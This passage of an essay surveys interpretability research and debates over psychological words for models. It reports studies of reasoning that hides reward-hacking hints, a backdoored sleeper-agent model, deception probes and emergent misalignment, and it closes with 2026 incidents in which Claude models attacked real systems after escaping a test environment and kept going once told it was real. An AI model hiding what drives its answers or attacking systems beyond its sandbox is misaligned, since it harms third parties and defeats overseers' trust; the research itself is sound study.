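The model also used this mechanism when it had not been asked for a sum. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A behavioural explanation of the model's answers to sums would not have led researchers to look at citations.

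Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are successes, so they show that the model can work in these ways but not how often it does.

### Written reasoning and introspective reports

The model described its addition after it answered. Newer "reasoning" models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can influence the result. The text may still leave out something that affected the answer.

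In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Comparing the answers with and without the hint was enough to show that the written reasoning had left out an influence, so the researchers did not need to look inside either model.

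In another experiment, they trained a model in six settings where it could earn a reward by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In August 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported a similar test in which some hints took several steps to decode. When a model needed to write out those steps to use the hint, its reasoning almost always showed that it had used it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of long calculations that a model has to write out than of simple influences such as a professor's opinion.

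Researchers have also tested whether models can report on their internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept to a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective settings. Some reports therefore depend on the state they describe, but a user can't assume that any particular report does. Later models may do better or worse.

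### Many mechanisms for the same behaviour

If a model's explanations of its own behavior are unreliable, researchers have to explain that behavior from the model's internals. But competing mechanistic explanations, sometimes a very large number of them, can pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues found with a small XOR network.

The network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR without error. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

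The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to units with perfect agreement, including at least one for each algorithm.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm located in different units as different explanations. The fact that two different algorithms both passed is more worrying. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

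The problem grew with the size of the network. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, but the number stopped falling at about four gates.

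Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently from such small networks. The far greater number of tasks a language model does might reduce the number of rival explanations, but its far larger size might increase it.

The intervention on the citation from *Polymer* shows that the last-digit feature has an effect, but other accounts of how the model adds are still possible.

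### Readable features in random networks

Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by scrambling a network's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activity of normal Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions with random parameters.

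They then scored the features automatically. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. It then received new examples with certain words marked and used the description to predict whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity well.

In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared. Features from that version scored close to chance.

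One explanation suggested by the control is that a random network still receives a consistent pattern for each word, and scrambling this pattern doesn't erase the differences between words. An autoencoder can therefore find an easily described feature, such as one active only on the word "serendipitous", even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The researchers claim that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something meaningful in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful there.

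Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they fixed the directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they kept the directions close to their random starting points. These partly random autoencoders nearly matched normal ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
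|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a few features identify a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely the features can edit the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison shows that these measures are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. The normal autoencoders' features may still be meaningful, since even the partly random autoencoders had learned something, such as when to activate each direction.

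Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many of them each autoencoder found. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, because they had captured the most common features. Missing rare features is a serious weakness for safety research, since a dangerous behaviour may depend on one of them.

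### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had used statistical tests common at the time, without correcting for the number of regions tested. If 1,000 unrelated regions each have a 5% chance of looking significant, about 50 will look significant by chance.

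*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from a language model with random parameters. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and many patterns in its internal activity appeared to correlate with whether the review was positive. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, also predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the false correlations, but not the probe's success. Random networks preserve information about their input, and positive and negative reviews use different words, so a probe can tell them apart. Its success shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the model uses it. The same doubt applies to the classifier that detected whether the trigger was active in Hubinger and colleagues' model, because prompts that mention 2023 and 2024 would probably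 produce different activity even in a random network.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. With 20 such versions, if training made no difference, a probe would score highest on the trained network about one time in 21, or 4.8%. Researchers should also report how much higher the trained network scored, because a small difference may be reliable without being important.

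This test doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well. For that problem, the paper asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The score of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*),

where D measures how far apart two answers are.

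The XOR lookup program shows why the choice of questions matters. Suppose one explanation is that the program finds the nearest stored row, and another is that it computes x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. If the questions ask only for the program's output on each of the four pairs of bits, both explanations have an average error of 0. Now add a fifth question about what the program will output for (0, 1) if someone changes the 1 stored in that row to 0. The first explanation correctly predicts 0. The second still gives 1 because its formula doesn't use stored rows, so its average error over the five questions rises to 0.2.

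Asking more questions, especially about interventions, can eliminate rival explanations but may not eliminate all of them. When several survive, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. Researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm have as much reason to accept this as those who only want useful predictions, because they can't claim to have found the true algorithm until the evidence singles it out.

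### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against the programme

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

Their first argument is that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Kästner and Crook draw the opposite conclusion from biology, where researchers have explained many complex systems by finding parts and working out what each does. The comparison with other sciences therefore doesn't settle whether neural networks have parts of a useful size.

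Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that nobody can compress terabytes of parameters into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They suspect that if this were possible, the model could have been much smaller. This is a strong objection to short explanations of a whole model, but explaining one output doesn't require compressing the whole model. For example, the explanation "The model identified the state as Texas and then found its capital" is one sentence long, and it correctly predicted what happened when the researchers substituted California.

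Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. An attribution graph, like a LIME explanation, also starts from a prompt somebody chose. A graph of how Hubinger and colleagues' model writes code when the year in the prompt is 2023 might contain no sign of what it does when the year is 2024.

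Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with the field's record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

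The article also cites the failures of saliency maps. Davies and Khakzar classify these maps as behavioural explanations, so the failures are poor evidence against mechanistic research. Its other examples are more relevant, and the results of Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues add to them.

Lindsey and colleagues had defended a different standard two months earlier. They compare their tools to a microscope, which people judge by the discoveries it makes possible. By that standard, the parallel paths for addition and their reuse in citations are real results. But they don't satisfy Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want a method that makes models safer and does so better than alternatives that take fewer resources. The comparison on harmful intent was a test of that kind, and the autoencoders did worse.

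Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, rather than a return to studying only inputs and outputs. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a characteristic such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns without tracing the circuits that produce them. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that removing whole layers often leaves most of a model's behaviour intact, which suggests that individual components matter less than their overall organisation.

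Changing such a pattern and measuring the output is close to what Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California. The two sides disagree mainly about how much detail is worth recovering. Representation engineering needs the same comparisons with random networks, because a pattern that seems useful can be a false discovery.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also question whether models reason in ways that people can understand. They suggest that sparse autoencoders may have produced disappointing results because a model's operations do not correspond neatly to human concepts. If so, labels such as "Texas" may accurately describe some of what happens inside a model but badly misdescribe the rest.

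## 2025 to 2026: human concepts and psychological words for what happens inside models

The third form of the charge that interpretability is anthropomorphic concerns labels such as "Texas". On this view, researchers find human concepts inside models because they look for them, and they miss whatever else the models contain.

### Finding what one looks for

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci and colleagues trace the problem to the methods themselves. A probe needs examples that people have labelled, for instance as true or false. Another method compares hidden units with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as textures and materials. To find a direction for a personality trait, researchers describe the trait, collect text that displays it and text that doesn't, and compare the model's activity on the two.

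An invented example shows what such a comparison leaves out. Suppose a layer has three units, and researchers record them on two deceptive prompts and two honest ones:

| Prompt | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Deceptive, B | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Honest, A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Honest, B | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The average activity is (4, 2, 5) on the deceptive prompts and (1, 2, 5) on the honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives the direction (3, 0, 0), which the researchers would label "deception". The largest difference in the table is in unit 3, which separates the A prompts from the B prompts, but it cancels out because nobody labelled the prompts that way.

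A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples and might find the distinction in unit 3. But Pierucci and colleagues point out that researchers commonly judge even these methods by whether the features get coherent labels. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that autoencoders have human theory built into them. The method rests on the assumptions that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, and some designs add the assumption that a weakly active feature is seldom important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think every method needs some assumptions of this kind.

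Pierucci and colleagues compare the result to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected aliens in such a large universe. Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts, perhaps because they have mostly searched for those. If researchers test a model for 50 human concepts and find 40, they know that it represents 80% of their list, but not what share of the model's own distinctions the list covers.

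The search for human concepts is biased, as critics charge, but it can still fail to find them. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the output could have stayed "Austin", but it changed. Comparing results with those from random networks is another check.

"Anthropocentric" is again a better word than "anthropomorphic" for most of this, because Texas is not a human trait. Pierucci and colleagues use "anthropocentric" themselves. "Anthropomorphic" fits labels such as "deception" and "planning" better, because people normally use those words for one another.

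### Distinctions without a human concept

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to look for *xeno-representations*, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They write *M* for all the distinctions a particular model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the remainder,

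*X* = *M* \ *H*.

*H* lies entirely inside *M*, because this definition leaves out any human concept that the model lacks.

A counting argument shows that there is room for *X*. Two on–off units have four possible states, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to pick out some of those states. "Exactly one unit is on" is one of the 16. Ten units have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ such distinctions, a number with 309 digits, so no language could have a short name for each. But nearly all of these distinctions are arbitrary, and a trained network uses very few. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a network uses any distinctions that people have no concept for.

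One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call all of these overturned expectations, but the model might group them by something more exact.

To show such a case, researchers would first find the pattern reliably, then change it and check that the output changes in a specific way that random changes of the same size do not produce. They would ask what the pattern means only after these steps. If its effects stayed stable but every attempt to describe it failed, it would be a candidate xeno-representation.

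But one description of a model can fail when another, which nobody has thought of yet, would work. For example, researchers trained a language model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello and wanted to know whether it represented the board. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of unit activities, did poorly at classifying each disc as black or white. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, and these worked well.

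A disc is black when either it belongs to the player about to move or it is White's turn, but not both. This is XOR, which no weighted sum of the two facts can compute. A model that represents "mine" and "White's turn" therefore has all the information needed to determine a disc's colour, but a linear probe for colour won't recover it.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite the Othello model as a warning that researchers may project their own categories onto a model. The case supports the warning, but it also shows that a concept researchers missed can be an ordinary one. Before 2023, the model's way of classifying discs might have looked alien, yet it depends on the concept "mine", which any player already has.

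### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, draw the sets differently. For them, *H* contains all human concepts and *M* all machine concepts, so each can contain something the other lacks:

| Region | Whose concepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* − *M* | Only people's | Any human concept that a model has not learned |
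| *H* ∩ *M* | Apparently both | Sentiment |
| *M* − *H* | Only the machine's | Whatever pattern led the program AlphaGo to its surprising 37th move in a 2016 game of Go |

Hewitt and colleagues expect many concepts in the overlap between human and machine concepts to turn out different on closer inspection. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated with how positive a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, with M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified. McDermott's proposal to rename UNDERSTAND as G0034 had a similar purpose, but the name sentiment_M also indicates which human concept the machine concept resembles.

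Hewitt and colleagues want people and models to develop a shared vocabulary, and have tried out a simple version. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word and train its embedding on examples of preferred responses, leaving the model's existing parameters unchanged. A user can then put the word in an ordinary prompt. One new word, length_H, controls response length, and another, diverse_H, makes responses more varied. A third, good_M, stands for the model's own standard of a good response in some domain.

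Only good_M names a machine concept, but Hewitt and colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. To learn what good_M means, someone has to study the responses the word produces, which is a behavioural investigation.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in existing words can't fully replace a new word, because it is harder to combine with other words. People could describe a house each time they mentioned one, but they couldn't easily use the description to form a word like "houseboat". A useful word must also be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact positions of the chairs around one table, while "thing" conveys almost nothing. They compare a complete account of a network's mechanism to a word for the chair positions, and tests of behaviour alone to "thing".

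Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues think this was plausible while models were catching up with people, but that the gap will widen as models surpass people. The question would then be whether people can learn the machines' concepts.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide machine-only concepts into merely unfamiliar ones, which people could learn with effort and good explanations, and "Alien Concepts", which people could never understand. If a model's behaviour depended heavily on alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability could not succeed.

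Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful alternative the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important for the behaviour of certain kinds of intelligence, given enough time and the right tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both forms as conjectures, without argument, and do not define which intelligences the principle covers.

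Some relevant evidence comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. They prepared the material as follows:

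1. They looked for a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity that scored higher along the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred than along one it had considered and rejected. Among the directions that passed, they chose the *v* that minimised |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, which favours directions that involve few units.
2. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
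3. They kept it only if another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it and use it in a task.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles, each consisting of a chess position and AlphaZero's solution.

As a simplified example of the second step, suppose the network has three units. Human games produce variation only in the first two, while AlphaZero's games produce variation in all three. A concept with the direction (3, 0, 4) has a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25. Human games can account for 9 of this, or 36%, and the other 64% is specific to AlphaZero's games.

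In one puzzle, most players would continue their attack on the kingside by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, the grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

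This is encouraging, but the study had only four participants and compared them with their own earlier performance, so practice with this kind of puzzle may explain part of the improvement. Choosing the same move as AlphaZero also doesn't show that a player uses the same concept, because a grandmaster could choose that move for a different reason, just as the two XOR programs reach the same answers in different ways.

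The third step more seriously limits what the study shows about Explanatory Optimism. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn and searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction. Their results show that some unfamiliar concepts are learnable, but they can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien.

The concepts Schut and colleagues taught may not have been very alien to begin with. They report that the concepts often combined known chess ideas in ways that break traditional principles. Pierucci and colleagues would not count such combinations as xeno-representations. Their example is a mermaid, which is imaginary but easy to understand because people already know what a woman and a fish are.

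### A rhyme chosen in advance

A direction in a chess program can be useful without a psychological name. Lindsey and colleagues used a psychological term when they described Claude 3.5 Haiku as planning its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet, and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could have improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. In that case, features for "rabbit" should not have been active much earlier. But the researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then changed the activity at that point and let the model continue:

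| Change at the line break | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| None | "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" |
| Suppress the "rabbit" features | "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Suppress them and activate features for "green" | A line ending in "the garden's green" |

They repeated the experiment on 25 poems, and in about 70% of cases the model ended its line with the word they had activated.

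The words before the rhyme also changed to suit each ending. The model compared hunger to a starving rabbit in one version and described it as a powerful habit in the other. This is hard to explain if the early features only made the final word more likely.

Researchers could describe all this without the word "planning", by saying that features for possible final words are active at the line break and affect both the final word and the words leading up to it. "Planning" is shorter, and it also raises further questions, such as whether the model would still end the line with the planned word if something made that word awkward to reach, or whether it plans a whole poem in the same way. The word is useful if it leads researchers to test such things, but it can also mislead them into assuming the answers.

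Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend describing AI systems by the specific capacities they have demonstrated. Here that would be the ability to select a rhyme several words ahead and write towards it. That description leaves open whether the model wants to finish the poem.

According to Friedman and Duede, the philosopher Williams has compared such features with what philosophers expect of an intention:

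| What an intention does | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|
| It helps bring about what it represents | Plausibly met |
| It can concern something in the future | Met for content at least ten tokens ahead |
| Its content can be abstract, so that several outcomes would satisfy it | Met |
| It involves a commitment, which settles the matter and resists reconsideration | Doubtful |
| It belongs to a wider system of plans | Doubtful |

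Williams doubts that the model is committed to the rhyme it chooses, because a rhyme it doesn't choose can still affect how it writes the line. He concludes that if these features are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people behave this way too, since someone with a good plan B often carries out plan A in a way that makes it easy to switch.

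The two sides agree about what happens inside the model but disagree about what human commitment is like, and further measurement of Claude could not settle that disagreement.

### Beliefs, and the case for starting with behaviour

Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* proposes describing models in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. He challenges researchers to achieve "thought logging", in which a system would record a model's relevant attitudes over time. A list of active features would not be enough, because features for Paris and France could both be active whether the model was treating Paris as the capital of France, doubting that it was, or writing a story in which it wasn't.

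Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify such attitudes just by finding an internal state that does some of what a belief does. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states affect what she says in court, and a probe trained to detect statements that a model treats as true might respond to both.

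Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to observe models in many kinds of conversation. They suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can use.

They support this with examples from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole fish. Only after watching the fish catch prey did they learn that narrow signals indicate prey. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

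Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour can show researchers what needs explaining, but it can't always provide the explanation. The couplet about the rabbit would read the same whether the model chose "rabbit" at the line break or at the last word. Testing more prompts might provide clues, but changing the features at the line break tests the timing directly.

They accept mechanistic research but reject the idea that it can answer these questions by itself. Their tests could help evaluate entries in Chalmers's log. An entry such as "believes that the capital is Paris" would be more convincing if the underlying state also changed with the evidence but not with the stakes.

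### "Deception"

The invented direction (3, 0, 0) separated deceptive prompts from honest ones, but it might represent dramatic language that happened to be more common in the deceptive prompts, rather than deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that real probes make this kind of mistake.

One paper tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception on text with no intent to deceive. Some of the text was sarcastic or came from a game that called for wrong answers. In other examples, the model played a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or recited or translated someone else's deceptive line. The probes often classified these examples as deceptive, so they seem to respond partly to falsehood or to deceptive-sounding text.

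Gupta and colleagues don't want researchers to stop using the word "deception". They want each study to define it. One possible definition is that a model makes false statements that increase its reward while it has access to the correct information. They also want researchers to state which kind of evidence they have:

- Behavioural evidence shows that the outputs fit the definition at a certain rate.
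- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has some effect, such as misleading people, and usually requires human participants if the effect is on people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows what produces the behaviour, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations.

The rhyme experiment provides causal-mechanistic evidence for a narrow claim about when the model selects a word. A study that only counts false statements provides behavioural evidence, even if its title contains the word "deception".

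Loose definitions can also change measured rates of misalignment. Gupta and colleagues studied "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly more generally. When they rescored the same responses with different automated judges and rules for borderline cases, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned. Researchers who found a rate of 6% after training on bad examples would therefore need to show that the bad examples caused it.

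Critics might reply that waiting for better evidence is dangerous. Demands for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco long after its harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring or further investigation before anyone understands the cause. But they think researchers should describe uncertain findings as uncertain, even when those findings justify action.

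### "Thinking", and methods unlike ours

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati and colleagues argue against calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking", because the word encourages people to read the text as a record of how the model found the answer.

Their group's experiments with small models support the warning. The researchers trained some models on mazes, with a written record of a search before each solution. They trained others with records from unrelated mazes, and these models solved about as many problems, sometimes more. Text can therefore help a model reach an answer without correctly describing any steps towards it.

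This doesn't show that the text is always irrelevant. METR's results with hints that took several steps to decode suggest that it sometimes matters, and the maze models were much smaller than commercial ones and had learned from artificial records. "Thinking" is a misleading label because it covers both text that contains the steps the answer depends on and text that only looks as if it does.

Millière and Rathkopf have warned against the opposite mistake of denying that a model has some ability just because it doesn't do the task as a person would. They call this mechanistic chauvinism. An example would be concluding that Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't really adding because it uses two parallel paths instead of carrying.

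The addition case suggests how to decide between these warnings. "Adds" names a task, so the word applies if the model gets sums right in general, whatever method it uses. "Carries the 1" names a method that this model does not use. "Plans" mostly names a task, here selecting an ending early and writing towards it. "Intends" implies more about the state behind the behaviour, which is why Williams needed a longer list of conditions.

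### A global workspace in a language model

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something that functions like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the difference with planning a shopping trip, which a person can describe, and adjusting one's posture, which usually happens unnoticed.

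Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the J-lens averages a pattern's effect on later outputs across many contexts to find which concepts the model is ready to put into words. Suppose a pattern raises the score for "spider" by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 in three contexts. Its average effect is 0.5. A pattern that raised the score by 1.5 in one context, lowered it by 1.5 in another and had no effect in the third would average 0. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

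The J-lens selects patterns by their effect on words, so the model's ability to report what is in the J-space is not surprising. The stronger test is whether the model can also use these patterns for reasoning and other flexible purposes, while most of its processing goes on without them. If so, "workspace" would be a fair description of what the patterns do, just as "planning" is a fair description of choosing a rhyme early. This would not settle whether the model experiences anything.

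Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as lying within a band of the model's intermediate layers. They exchanged several rounds of questions and answers with Jack Lindsey while Anthropic was revising the report, partly in response to their queries. The exchange let them request further tests, but it also made their commentary less independent than a later replication by another group would be.

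The J-lens is an extreme case of the search that Pierucci and colleagues criticise, since it finds only what the model can express in words. They still see a use for it, because comparing the J-space with the rest of a model's activity might show how much of that activity the model cannot directly express in words. They mention another method that translates a model's activity into a written description and then tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The reconstruction error would indicate how much the description had lost. Some of that loss could come from a poor description, so not all of it would be evidence of concepts that people lack.

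### Words for the character and words for the network

Marks, Lindsey and Olah have defended some human psychological language with the Persona Selection Model. In Pierucci and colleagues' summary, a language model first learns from huge amounts of text to simulate many different characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If this is right, people can describe the Assistant's beliefs and dispositions in roughly human terms, because it is the kind of character found in human writing.

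They contrast this with the "Shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, on which the underlying network has its own, possibly "alien or inscrutable", goals and only acts the part of the Assistant. Psychological words might then describe the Assistant's behaviour well without reliably predicting what the network would do in other circumstances. Even if the persona account is right, it supports psychological descriptions of the Assistant as a whole, as Dennett's intentional stance does, but doesn't show that a direction labelled "honesty" is the Assistant's honesty.

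Security incidents from 2026 show how uncertain such descriptions can be. Pierucci and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error in the test environment let the models reach real systems, which they attacked. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not.

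When Anthropic's researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude did not reliably stop attacking. If it had attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, convincing it otherwise should have stopped the attacks. Claude may have kept that belief despite the evidence, or its written statements may not have reflected what guided its actions. Analysis of internal activity gave weak evidence that models' statements were sometimes more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic revised its earlier account of the incidents and cautioned against inferring what Claude "believed" only from what it had written.
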